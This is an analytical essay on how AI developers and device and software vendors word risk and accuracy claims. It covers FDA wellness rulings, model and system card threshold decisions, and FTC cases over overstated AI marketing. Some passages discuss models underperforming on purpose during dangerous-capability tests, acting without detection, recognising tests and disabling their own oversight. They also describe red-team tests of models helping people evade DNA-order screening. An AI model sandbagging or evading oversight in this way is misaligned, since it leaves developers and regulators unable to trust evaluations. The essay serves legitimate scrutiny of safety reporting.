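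Whoop's fitness band gives wearers a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The company argued that this was a wellness feature, which the law exempts if it is unrelated to diagnosing disease. The FDA replied in a July 2025 letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure. It cited the company's phrase "medical-grade health & performance insights" and the feature's design, a gauge in green, yellow and orange. Whoop had added disclaimers, but the FDA considered them too weak to outweigh the design and pointed to evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

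Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025) adds that the FDA had cleared the first wearable blood pressure monitor days earlier, so at least one manufacturer had gone through the review that Whoop had skipped. Whoop refused to turn the feature off, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

Whoop may well have had decent evidence. It reported training its model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep from over 11,000 members and checking the results against clinical readings, and SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* notes that the FDA hadn't questioned its accuracy. But the agency hadn't reviewed that evidence for authorisation, and it considered the stakes high. Somebody with dangerous blood pressure could get a falsely low reading and believe they were fine.

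In June 2026 the FDA closed its warning letter to Whoop over a blood pressure feature. Reuter (2026), in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*, reports that Whoop's changes had satisfied the agency's requirements for wellness devices. In the letter itself, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), the FDA says only that it "does not intend to enforce" the device rules against the feature as modified, and that this applies to no other product or later change. Whoop could fairly claim that the FDA has closed the warning letter, but not that the FDA has found the feature's readings accurate.

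### Looser rules in 2026

The FDA said it closed the Whoop case because the company had changed the product and its labelling, and because the agency had revised its policy on wellness products. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. In 2025 the agency wrote that estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function". Under the new policy, dated 6 January 2026, a non-invasive product can estimate blood pressure without device review if the manufacturer offers the estimate solely for wellness and meets other conditions.

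In the same month, the FDA loosened its policy on clinical decision support software, which advises health professionals. The law exempts some of this software from device regulation if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA had previously treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device. It now generally doesn't enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions.

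Both changes make the manufacturer's wording more important, since nobody at the FDA will have checked the evidence before sale. The changes may still be sensible, because reviewing every fitness band would take time that the agency could spend on riskier products. Even before them, the agency regulated only a subset of the AI used in health care, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) points out. But "wellness" now covers some numbers that look exactly like clinical ones, and many users will treat them as clinical.

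The rules for generative AI are less settled. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August, which had drawn more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Chatbots fit badly into a system based on intended use because users decide what to ask them. Sensitivity and specificity are also hard to apply to chatbots because both measures require a fixed question with a right answer.

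The terms used for AI pose a smaller problem. RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as ‘super intelligence’ going forward* reports that the FDA began using "super intelligence" for AI in its official documents in November 2026. A manufacturer that copied the term onto a label for software that measures heart chambers would almost certainly mislead its customers, even though the regulator uses the same term.

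### Do labels change what people do?

Critics argue that hardly anyone reads labels and that manufacturers write them mainly to protect themselves in court. Decent evidence supports both complaints, though most of it concerns drug labels.

In 1998 the FDA strengthened the warnings on cisapride, a heartburn drug that could disturb the heart's rhythm, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about the change. Smalley and colleagues (2000), in *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride*, studied prescriptions at three sites. In the year before the change, 26, 30 and 60 per cent of users had a condition or took another medicine that made the drug unsafe for them. In the year after, 24, 28 and 58 per cent did. A contraindication is the strongest of the three grades of limiting statement, but here it barely changed what doctors prescribed.

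Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) found signs of defensive writing in *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling*. The average label they studied listed about 70 side effects, and some listed more than 500. Companies risk a lawsuit if they leave out a side effect but risk very little by adding one more to a list of 70. The resulting list is a kind of underclaim, because a doctor can't pick out the few dangers that matter.

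Whoop's disclaimers failed in much the same way, if the FDA is right about how people used the feature. So a manufacturer shouldn't rely on a label statement to control a risk.

But people other than the device's user also read labels. Hospital buyers can compare them, and regulators can hold a company to them. The FDA built most of its case against SeniorLife from the company's own statements, which it could do whether or not any customer had read them.

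The FDA's draft suggests showing users important information on the device's screen when they need it. That is probably better than putting it deep in a manual, but doctors ignore on-screen information too. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts. If software can check a limit, the manufacturer can build in the check. The eye program could refuse photographs that are blurred or come from a camera it hasn't been tested with, so these limits would apply even if the clinic's staff hadn't read the precaution.

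## Risk statements in model cards and system cards

AI developers, unlike the makers of medical devices, decide for themselves what to put in a model card or system card, and they run most of the tests it is based on.

### From two pages to two hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed that each trained model come with a one- to two-page document explaining what the model was for, which uses were out of scope and how the developer had tested it. The proposal particularly emphasized breaking results down by group, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. The sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs showed that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than other groups.

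Developers often publish model cards without completing the sections that limit their claims. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. About 74 per cent had a completed training section, but only 17 per cent had a completed limitations section and 15 per cent a completed evaluation section. Many of these cards belong to small projects with few users, so the figures aren't a fair guide to large companies. But a blank limitations section is a problem on any card, because readers can't tell whether the developer found no limitations or never looked for any.

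The largest developers now write far longer documents. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compares eight of them and notes that Anthropic's card for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages. The company's more recent cards exceed 200 pages. These documents now also have to justify a release. Most do so by comparing the model with thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards.

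### Four threshold decisions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model sold in two forms, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's decisions from November. The Google DeepMind example is older and comes from Samadi's account of Gemini 3 Pro, which Gemini 4 has replaced.

| Model | Threshold | Developer's decision |
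| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1: gives people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | "conservatively treated" as reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-2: can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | "does not cross" |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical for hacking; High for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement | "meets" |
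| Gemini 3 Pro | Any of Google's Critical Capability Levels | Not reached |

OpenAI's "meets" is the plainest wording. "Conservatively treated" describes what Anthropic did and leaves open what the model can do, which is reasonable if the company doesn't know. But Anthropic states this decision with three levels of confidence. In the summary it judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Later it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and after presenting the test results it concludes only that the model "may cross" it. Someone who reads only the summary gets the strongest claim. This is an overclaim, though exaggerating the danger is less worrying than understating it.

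When Google reports that a model has "not reached" a dangerous level of capability, it does not indicate how close the model is to that level. Google's framework includes alert thresholds, which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous, but "not reached" could describe a model that has set off an alert or one that is far from doing so.

### Following a claim from test to remaining risk

Anthropic's decision on CB-2 is hard to check because Mythos 5.1 did well on many of the tests. In one, the model had to work out what made some RNA sequences score higher than others and then design better ones. It beat the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, and one of its eight attempts predicted scores more accurately than any participant. In another exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists and the model to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the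 plant specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists.

Anthropic calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and bases its decision largely on weaknesses that expert testers noticed in the model. The model rarely produced new ideas, reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it, and sometimes misreported a paper's findings. Biology experts who used it to plan an attack gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. None of them gave it a 4, which would mean its help was comparable to a world-leading expert's.

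These are good reasons for doubting that the model could replace such an expert. But an outside reader can't follow the reasoning at two points. One is the step from the ratings to the threshold, because Anthropic doesn't explain what pattern of ratings would have changed its mind. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that Anthropic admits in its policy that it can't specify in advance exactly which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

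The other is the version tested, since the experts generally used an earlier snapshot without the usual safety training. Anthropic suspects that this snapshot's weaknesses were more pronounced than the released model's. So some of the evidence that the released model is too weak comes from a model that may have been weaker. Anthropic discloses this and says it "modestly" reduces its confidence, but gives no side-by-side comparison that would let readers judge the size of the reduction.

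As a precaution, Anthropic also kept the wider biology safeguards it had introduced for the previous Mythos model. It describes the remaining catastrophic risk from CB-1 abilities as "low, but still not negligible".

The same difficulty returned in November with Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's results from a similar exercise. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in the time without the model. The graders' estimates and the participants' judgments are guesses about what would have happened without the model, which a comparison group could have measured. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of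 CB-2 but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

OpenAI's biology claim for GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to follow, partly because its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests relevant to the High and Critical thresholds. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) adds an outside account, in which the model scored about 61 per cent on a hard virology test where experts average about 22 per cent.

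OpenAI's layered safeguards against biological misuse include the model's own refusals and separate classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested the model by asking for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1 per cent of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request without help from the classifiers.

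Throughout the testing, the variants with full production safeguards refused every request on this task. OpenAI could therefore have truthfully claimed a 100 per cent refusal rate while one of the layers was barely working. The two-layer result is much more informative, because attackers may get around a classifier and some approved customers have it turned off. It still doesn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found the new models worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's rules) and made them refuse more high-risk requests to compensate.

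Readers had to consult three documents for Gemini 3 Pro. The short model card contains the conclusion about thresholds. A separate report defines the thresholds and explains why Google considered the release acceptable. A supplement on methods discloses that some of the scores for rival models came from those models' developers. Samadi thinks such a set of documents can be clearer than one huge report, provided readers have a stable way to navigate it. But people may share the card without the other documents, and nobody can check the conclusion from the card alone.

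### From a failed test to a missing ability

When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, the developer needs several further premises to conclude that it lacks the ability.

1. **The testers got the best out of it.** OpenAI's framework treats one round of testing as a lower bound, according to Samadi, since better tools or prompts may reveal more later. Anthropic describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "challenging and error-prone" even for experienced researchers.
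2. **The model didn't hold back.** Even Anthropic's version without safety training refused or underperformed on a few of the biology tasks. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores, which solves part of the problem, but it can't exclude a deliberately wrong answer that looks like an honest mistake.
3. **The version tested is the version released.** SecureBio's two variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with classifiers off had refusal rates of 2.1 and 100 per cent, less than two weeks apart.
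4. **Anything with the ability would pass.** In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past suppliers' checks and still assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten viruses. But Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject some approaches that would work and accept some that wouldn't, and it plans to drop the test.
5. **The score is stable.** Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56, and on the new one it lost by 0.55 to 0.59. Anthropic reasonably treats such differences as meaningless, but a pass mark of 0.57 would have switched which model passed.
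6. **Testing the model covers what people could do with it.** An attacker also has their own skills. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, so the same model might be harmless to a novice and useful to a specialist.

Developers can strengthen each premise, for example by testing the final version or trying several kinds of prompt, but they can rarely establish all six. They can usually claim only that the tested version did not complete certain tasks when certain people tried to make it do so.

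High scores don't establish that a model has the ability either, which matters more now that models pass so many of these tests. Anthropic argues that a high score on the RNA task doesn't make Mythos 5.1 a substitute for a leading expert, and it is probably right. But if a low score counts as evidence against the ability and a high score doesn't count as evidence for it, no test result can lead to an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic could avoid this by specifying a set of results, before the next round of tests, that would make it conclude that a model had crossed CB-2.

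### "Cannot rule out"

A developer that can't show that a model lacks an ability may say it "cannot rule out" the ability. Anthropic took this position when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It applied its ASL-3 protections, a set of stricter measures against misuse and theft, although it hadn't established that the model reached the threshold for them.

The company had a specific reason for concern. In one trial, people tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. According to Samadi, the card described a zone where the company could rule the ability out, a zone where it could rule it in, and a middle zone for cases like this. Uncertainty in the middle zone led to stronger protections.

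Two months later, OpenAI did something similar. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, it announced a decision "to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, which brought in the associated safeguards. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and presented the decision as precautionary.

Precaution of this kind makes sense when

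*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the model has the ability, *L* is the harm that would result, *r* is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *c* is what the safeguards cost. For a weapon that could kill many thousands of people, even a small *p* is enough. But "cannot rule out" doesn't tell the reader how large *p* is. The trial result was what made the argument for Opus 4 a good one.

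The phrase can also let a company avoid determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic explains that once it has put the safeguards for a threshold in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. This is an efficient use of staff, but it also means that more than a year after Opus 4, the company still can't say with full confidence whether much stronger models have reached CB-1. The answer would matter if Anthropic wanted to relax the safeguards, or if outsiders wanted to know how much depends on them.

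"Inconclusive" can work the same way. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and measured the effect on simulated people. Both reasons are fair, but the second would apply equally to a low score, so a low score could not have provided much reassurance either.

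When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a danger, what it does next can help show whether the statement is a precaution or an excuse. A developer that changes nothing has only disclosed its uncertainty. For Opus 4, by contrast, Anthropic accepted extra cost and stricter limits on its own product.

### Low, very low and not negligible

Developers also have to describe the risk that remains after safeguards. At different times in 2026, Anthropic used "very low" and "low" to describe the risk that one of its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions.

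| Date | Statement about this risk |
| --- | --- |
| 25 June | Correction to the Fable 5 card: "low" should have been "very low" |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5: "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| 24 July | Opus 5: nothing newly concerning compared with Fable 5, which was "very low" |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1: "low rather than very low" |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 corrects a risk label that was wrong for about two weeks. No outside reader could have spotted the error by comparing the label with the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 shows that a risk can rise without its label changing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 argues by comparison, much as a device maker seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an older one. By September Anthropic had raised its general assessment to "low", so the comparison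 now relies on a label the company has abandoned.

In the September card, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking tests. Evidence can therefore change the label, but it is unclear how much is needed. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat better than Anthropic's previous models at acting without detection, yet Anthropic leaves the risk at "low".

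Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the argument behind the label into eight claims. The first three columns below come from that report, and the last suggests what could count against each claim.

| Claim | Anthropic's wording | Doubt it acknowledges | A result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models lack strong covert abilities | "unlikely" to have them | The abilities may be stronger than it believes | A model completes more than a stated share of secret side tasks undetected |
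| No model has severe hidden faults that affect its behaviour everywhere | "very unlikely" | Models may recognise tests more often than it thinks | Auditors miss such a fault after colleagues deliberately plant one |
| Faults that appear only in some situations would do little harm | expected harm is "low" | Some may be harder to find and more harmful than expected | Monitoring of real use finds a serious kind that testing missed |

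Anthropic also says that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model does have a severe hidden fault. If "very unlikely" means a 5 per cent chance of such a fault and "somewhat likely" means a 60 per cent chance that the safeguards contain it, the chance of a fault they wouldn't contain is 0.05 × 0.4, or one in 50. If the terms mean 0.1 and 75 per cent, it is one in 4,000. Both readings fit the words, and most people would want to know which one the company meant before they accepted that the risk was "low". Even rough ranges would help, as long as Anthropic presented them as judgements.

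A testable version would also define the harm and the period. For example, a company could write, "We put the chance that this model causes more than 1,000 deaths in the next year at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000." A single year without a disaster couldn't show whether the estimate was right, but reviewers could dispute the range, and the company could commit to raising it if, say, a monitor caught a model disabling its own oversight.

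Outside reviewers have mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions but criticised how it reached them. METR reviewed the company's first report of this kind in 2025 and agreed that the overall risk was "very low", but had doubts about some of the argument and evidence. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is "low", but describes the company's risk assessments as "a function of vibes", in which staff gather a lot of data and then make a judgement that the data don't determine. Anthropic also has Claude review its risk assessment and publishes the review, which may catch errors but does not count as independent.

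### Standards for reporting

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, written with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. It asks developers to report enough for an outsider to judge each test:

- how the test relates to a particular threat
- how the testers built and scored it
- which version they tested, and how they tried to get its best performance
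- the results, with their uncertainty
- how people did on the same test
- how the results affected the developer's conclusion, including what would have changed it

The last item addresses Mowshowitz's complaint. STREAM includes a three-page template, so a developer can't easily claim that reporting is too much work. A developer could follow STREAM perfectly and still report a bad test, but readers would be able to see that it was bad.

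SecureBio reviewed its work on GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1, a standard for transparent outside assessments. It disclosed that OpenAI had suggested ways to get the best performance from the model but hadn't controlled SecureBio's methods. It also gave the dates it received each version. SecureBio had access for less than three weeks before delivering its final report.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a "model report" for the most capable models. The developer has to justify its view that the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margin, and identify conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must also include, for each relevant test, at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model was asked and how it responded. Random selection prevents the developer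 from picking flattering examples. But the full report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators covering topics such as training data, computing power, risks and effects on society. In the December 2025 edition, the average score for 13 companies was 41, down from 58 the year before.

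| Company | Score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

The researchers made the indicators harder and changed some of the companies, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. Scores also don't measure how well a company's safety claims match its evidence. For example, Anthropic loses points for not disclosing details of its training data, which have little bearing on whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-2. IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can disclose far more than its rivals, although IBM's models aren't among the most capable and it has fewer dangerous details to withhold.

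### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers give several reasons for leaving things out, and some are stronger than others.

The best reason to withhold details of an evaluation is security, since a full account of how a model helped to plan a biological attack would help an attacker. This justifies hiding the questions, the answers and the names of the biological agents, but not how many people took part, how the graders scored them or what result would have triggered a threshold, because those details would be of little use to an attacker.

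Secrecy can also keep a test valid. Anthropic's RNA test uses unpublished sequences, so models can't have seen the answers in training. In OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI as saying the test uses 21 results that seven academics haven't yet shared publicly. Outsiders can't rerun such a test, but the developer could give it to a trusted third party or publish the questions after retiring them.

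Trade secrets are the most awkward reason for withholding information, because that information is sometimes the evidence for a claim. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company decided that Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed it, partly because internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI. Anthropic redacted many of those measures from the public version of its August report. Competitors could learn from them, but without them readers can't check the claim, and the model may be close to the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz strongly objects to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either.

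METR's estimate isn't conclusive, since much depends on what counts as "sustained" and "attributable to AI". Anthropic could let an outside reviewer see the unredacted figures and publish a conclusion about this one threshold. It could also publish a range, such as "between 1.5 and 2", which would show readers how close it thinks it is to the threshold while revealing little about its methods.

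## Vendor claims found to be overstated, and the penalties

A school or hospital choosing an AI product usually gets a sales page with an accuracy figure, a "trust" page about security, a contract, and perhaps a data sheet. It rarely gets anything like a 200-page system card. American regulators have taken action over a fair number of claims in the documents buyers do get, usually with modest financial penalties.

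### What sellers put in writing

Vendors often give accuracy figures without stating the conditions under which they were measured. Quartz quotes a fact sheet in which the facial recognition company IntelliVision claimed accuracy "as high as +99%". That phrase describes only the best result, so it would fit a product that scored 99 per cent on passport photographs and 80 per cent at a dark front door.

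Vendors' trust pages mostly list security certificates and SOC 2 reports, which don't show whether the AI gives correct answers. The contract often withdraws part of what the sales page offered, typically by providing the software "as is", giving no warranty that its output is accurate, and making the customer responsible for checking it. Such a disclaimer can limit what a customer recovers in court, especially if the contract also replaces all earlier statements, but it doesn't stop a regulator from acting on the sales page.

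The EU's AI Act sets a higher standard for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 13 requires instructions for use with "concise, complete, correct and clear" information, including:

- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy a user can expect, the metrics behind it, and known circumstances that could change it
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
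- performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate
- what users need to know to interpret the output
- the arrangements for human oversight and maintenance

"As high as +99%" would hardly satisfy the accuracy requirement. But Article 13 covers instructions, not advertisements, so a provider with a careful manual could still make careless claims in its advertising. The EU has also postponed the requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

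### How overclaims come to light

The best-known independent test of a vendor's figure concerns the sepsis alarm mentioned earlier. Epic told hospitals that its model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

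At the alarm threshold tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. It missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the sepsis patients it caught.

The Michigan figures come from one hospital and describe the model before Epic revised it in 2022. Epic objected that customers are supposed to tune the model before using it. Critics replied that the model used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input, so it could look accurate by flagging cases that doctors already suspected. The revised model relied less on those orders and used a more standard definition of sepsis, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own data first.

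LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its AI legal research tool. In a preregistered 2024 study, Varun Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, put 202 legal questions to several products. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law or the facts wrong, or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis's tool hallucinated on about 17 per cent of questions, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool on about 33 per cent, and plain GPT-4 on about 43 per cent.

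With 202 questions, the 95 per cent interval for the LexisNexis figure runs from about 12 to 23 per cent. Some questions contained false premises, such as why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she had joined the majority, so the rate in ordinary work may have been lower, but it was clearly not zero. LexisNexis answered that it had promised genuine links, not perfect answers, and a careful reading of its slogan supports this. But a busy lawyer will see "100% hallucination-free" and assume that it applies to the answer.

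Both companies have since updated their tools, so these percentages are also out of date. In October 2025 the testing firm Vals AI reported that three other legal research products and ChatGPT all outscored a group of lawyers, but neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. Missing vendors are a recurring weakness of independent tests. Thomson Reuters at first refused the Stanford team access to its Westlaw tool, and granted it only after the team published results for a different product.

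Regulators can demand information from companies that researchers can't. When Texas investigated Pieces Technologies, which sells AI summaries of hospital records, the company had to sit for an interview and hand over the calculations behind its error rates, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive. Examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked the investment firm Delphia about its AI in 2021, and Delphia admitted that it hadn't built the system it described.

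Customers find some failures by accident, as one school did when a security scanner missed a knife, but rare errors are hard for them to detect. If a vendor claims one serious error in 100,000 summaries and the real rate is one in 10,000, a hospital that carefully checks 10,000 summaries still has a 37 per cent chance of finding no serious errors.

Journalists and insiders exposed two of the companies discussed below. According to Fortune (2025), The Information reported in 2022 that the shopping app Nate used human labour instead of AI, and prosecutors charged its founder three years later. The news site 404 Media published the sales deck for Cox Media Group's "Active Listening" advertising service. Insiders also have a financial reason to speak up, because the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects, but only in cases with sanctions above $1 million. That threshold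 excludes most of the small firms that exaggerate their AI.

### The American advertising test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone was deceived.

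The FTC judges an advertisement by the net impression it conveys, including through its headline, pictures and omissions, so a true sentence can still be deceptive. If the advertisement is aimed at a particular group, such as head teachers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it. A misleading interpretation counts even if only a significant minority of reasonable consumers would reach it, so a vendor has to consider the range of things readers will infer, not just the most common one.

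Fine print rarely corrects a false headline claim, because a disclosure can qualify a claim but not contradict it, and people have to notice and understand it. Suppose a text detector is 98 per cent accurate on student essays and far less accurate on everything else. Advertising it as "98% accurate" with a footnote about essays would still mislead most buyers. The vendor could avoid this by writing "98% accurate on student essays" instead.

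The FTC applied this reasoning to Intuit, whose advertisements repeatedly called TurboTax "free" while small print limited the offer to simple returns. In March 2026 a federal appeals court vacated the FTC's order. The ruling questioned the FTC's use of its own in-house judges for such cases, so the agency may have to take more disputes to court (PPC Land, 2026). The ruling affects settlements less, because the company agrees to the terms.

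An advertiser must also have evidence for a factual claim, called substantiation, before making it, so a claim that turns out to be true can still break the rule. How much evidence it needs depends on the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. A company that writes "tests prove" must have at least the tests it refers to.

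Nobody has settled what evidence is enough to support a claim about AI. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) expects that it will include information about both testing and training. Under the rule of three, a detector would have to classify at least about 150 randomly chosen texts without a mistake to support the claim "over 98 per cent accurate". If the claim covers blog posts, news and advertising copy separately, it needs about 150 of each.

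Puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that reasonable buyers don't rely on it, is exempt. An example is "the most exciting AI you'll ever use". The exemption doesn't cover claims that can be checked. IntelliVision's claim of "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market" could be checked, though it may sound like puffery, because the US standards agency NIST tests facial recognition programs and publishes the results. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* says those results undermined the company's claims.

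### Five claims about performance

The FTC brought the first four cases in this table, and Texas brought the last. All five companies settled, so no court has ruled on the allegations.

| Company | Claim | What the regulator found or alleged | Main sanctions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workado | Detects AI-written text with "98 percent" accuracy | About 53 per cent on non-academic text | Must email customers and hold evidence for future claims; no payment |
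| IntelliVision | Face recognition with "zero gender or racial bias", trained on millions of faces | No adequate evidence on bias; images of about 100,000 people | Must have reliable tests for future claims; no payment |
| Evolv | Scanners detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | Missed weapons and flagged laptops and water bottles | Some schools may cancel their contracts; no payment |
| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | Never tested against the standard of a human lawyer | $193,000, and notice to subscribers |
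| Pieces Technologies | Severe hallucination rate "<1 per 100,000" | "Likely inaccurate" | Must define its metrics and explain its methods for five years; no payment |

Workado applied its accuracy claim too broadly. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company had trained or fine-tuned its model to classify academic writing, but its customers mostly submitted marketing copy. The detector's 53 per cent accuracy applies to AI-generated text. The advertisement implied that the detector would miss about two of every 100 such pieces, but it would miss about 47. The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. The order bars Workado from claiming any accuracy for its detector unless the company already has reliable evidence when it makes the claim.

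A claim of "zero bias" is hard to support because no finite test can show that two groups have exactly the same error rate, only that any difference is probably smaller than some figure. "Bias" could also mean either unequal error rates or unfair treatment more generally. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, argued in a concurring statement that a company that leaves the word undefined must substantiate every reasonable meaning. That seems right, and it would apply equally to "safe". The FTC also objected to IntelliVision's claim of "millions of faces", because the company had photographs of about 100,000 people and had used software to make variants of them. A model learns much less about human variety from ten altered pictures of one person than from pictures of ten people.

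Evolv's advertising hid a trade-off between detecting weapons and avoiding false alarms. According to the FTC, an Evolv scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and the knife was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 per cent. If that means half of all harmless visitors, staff would have to search 500 of every 1,000 pupils. Evolv might have been able to show that its scanners caught most weapons at one setting or flagged few harmless people at another, but it advertised both at once, along with a 70 per cent saving on labour.

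The FTC (2025) alleged that DoNotPay neither tested whether its chatbot worked at the level of a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to review its legal features. The FTC read the company's advertising as a whole and concluded that it offered a substitute for professional advice, even though the phrase "robot lawyer" might pass for a joke on its own.

The Pieces case is the least clear of the five. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which are the same threshold. Neither figure came with a definition of "severe" or a denominator. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so if the rate was per summary, up to 54 severe errors would have been consistent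 with the claim.

Supporting such a rate would take about 300,000 error-free trials. Pieces had a serious process for finding errors, in which a second AI searched a random sample of summaries and passed suspicious ones to a doctor. But any error the second AI missed would never reach the doctor or the statistics. Texas called the rates "likely inaccurate" without publishing a better estimate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figures and pointed out that the industry has no standard for classifying hallucinations. An outsider can't tell who was right about the number, which is a good reason to require the definition.

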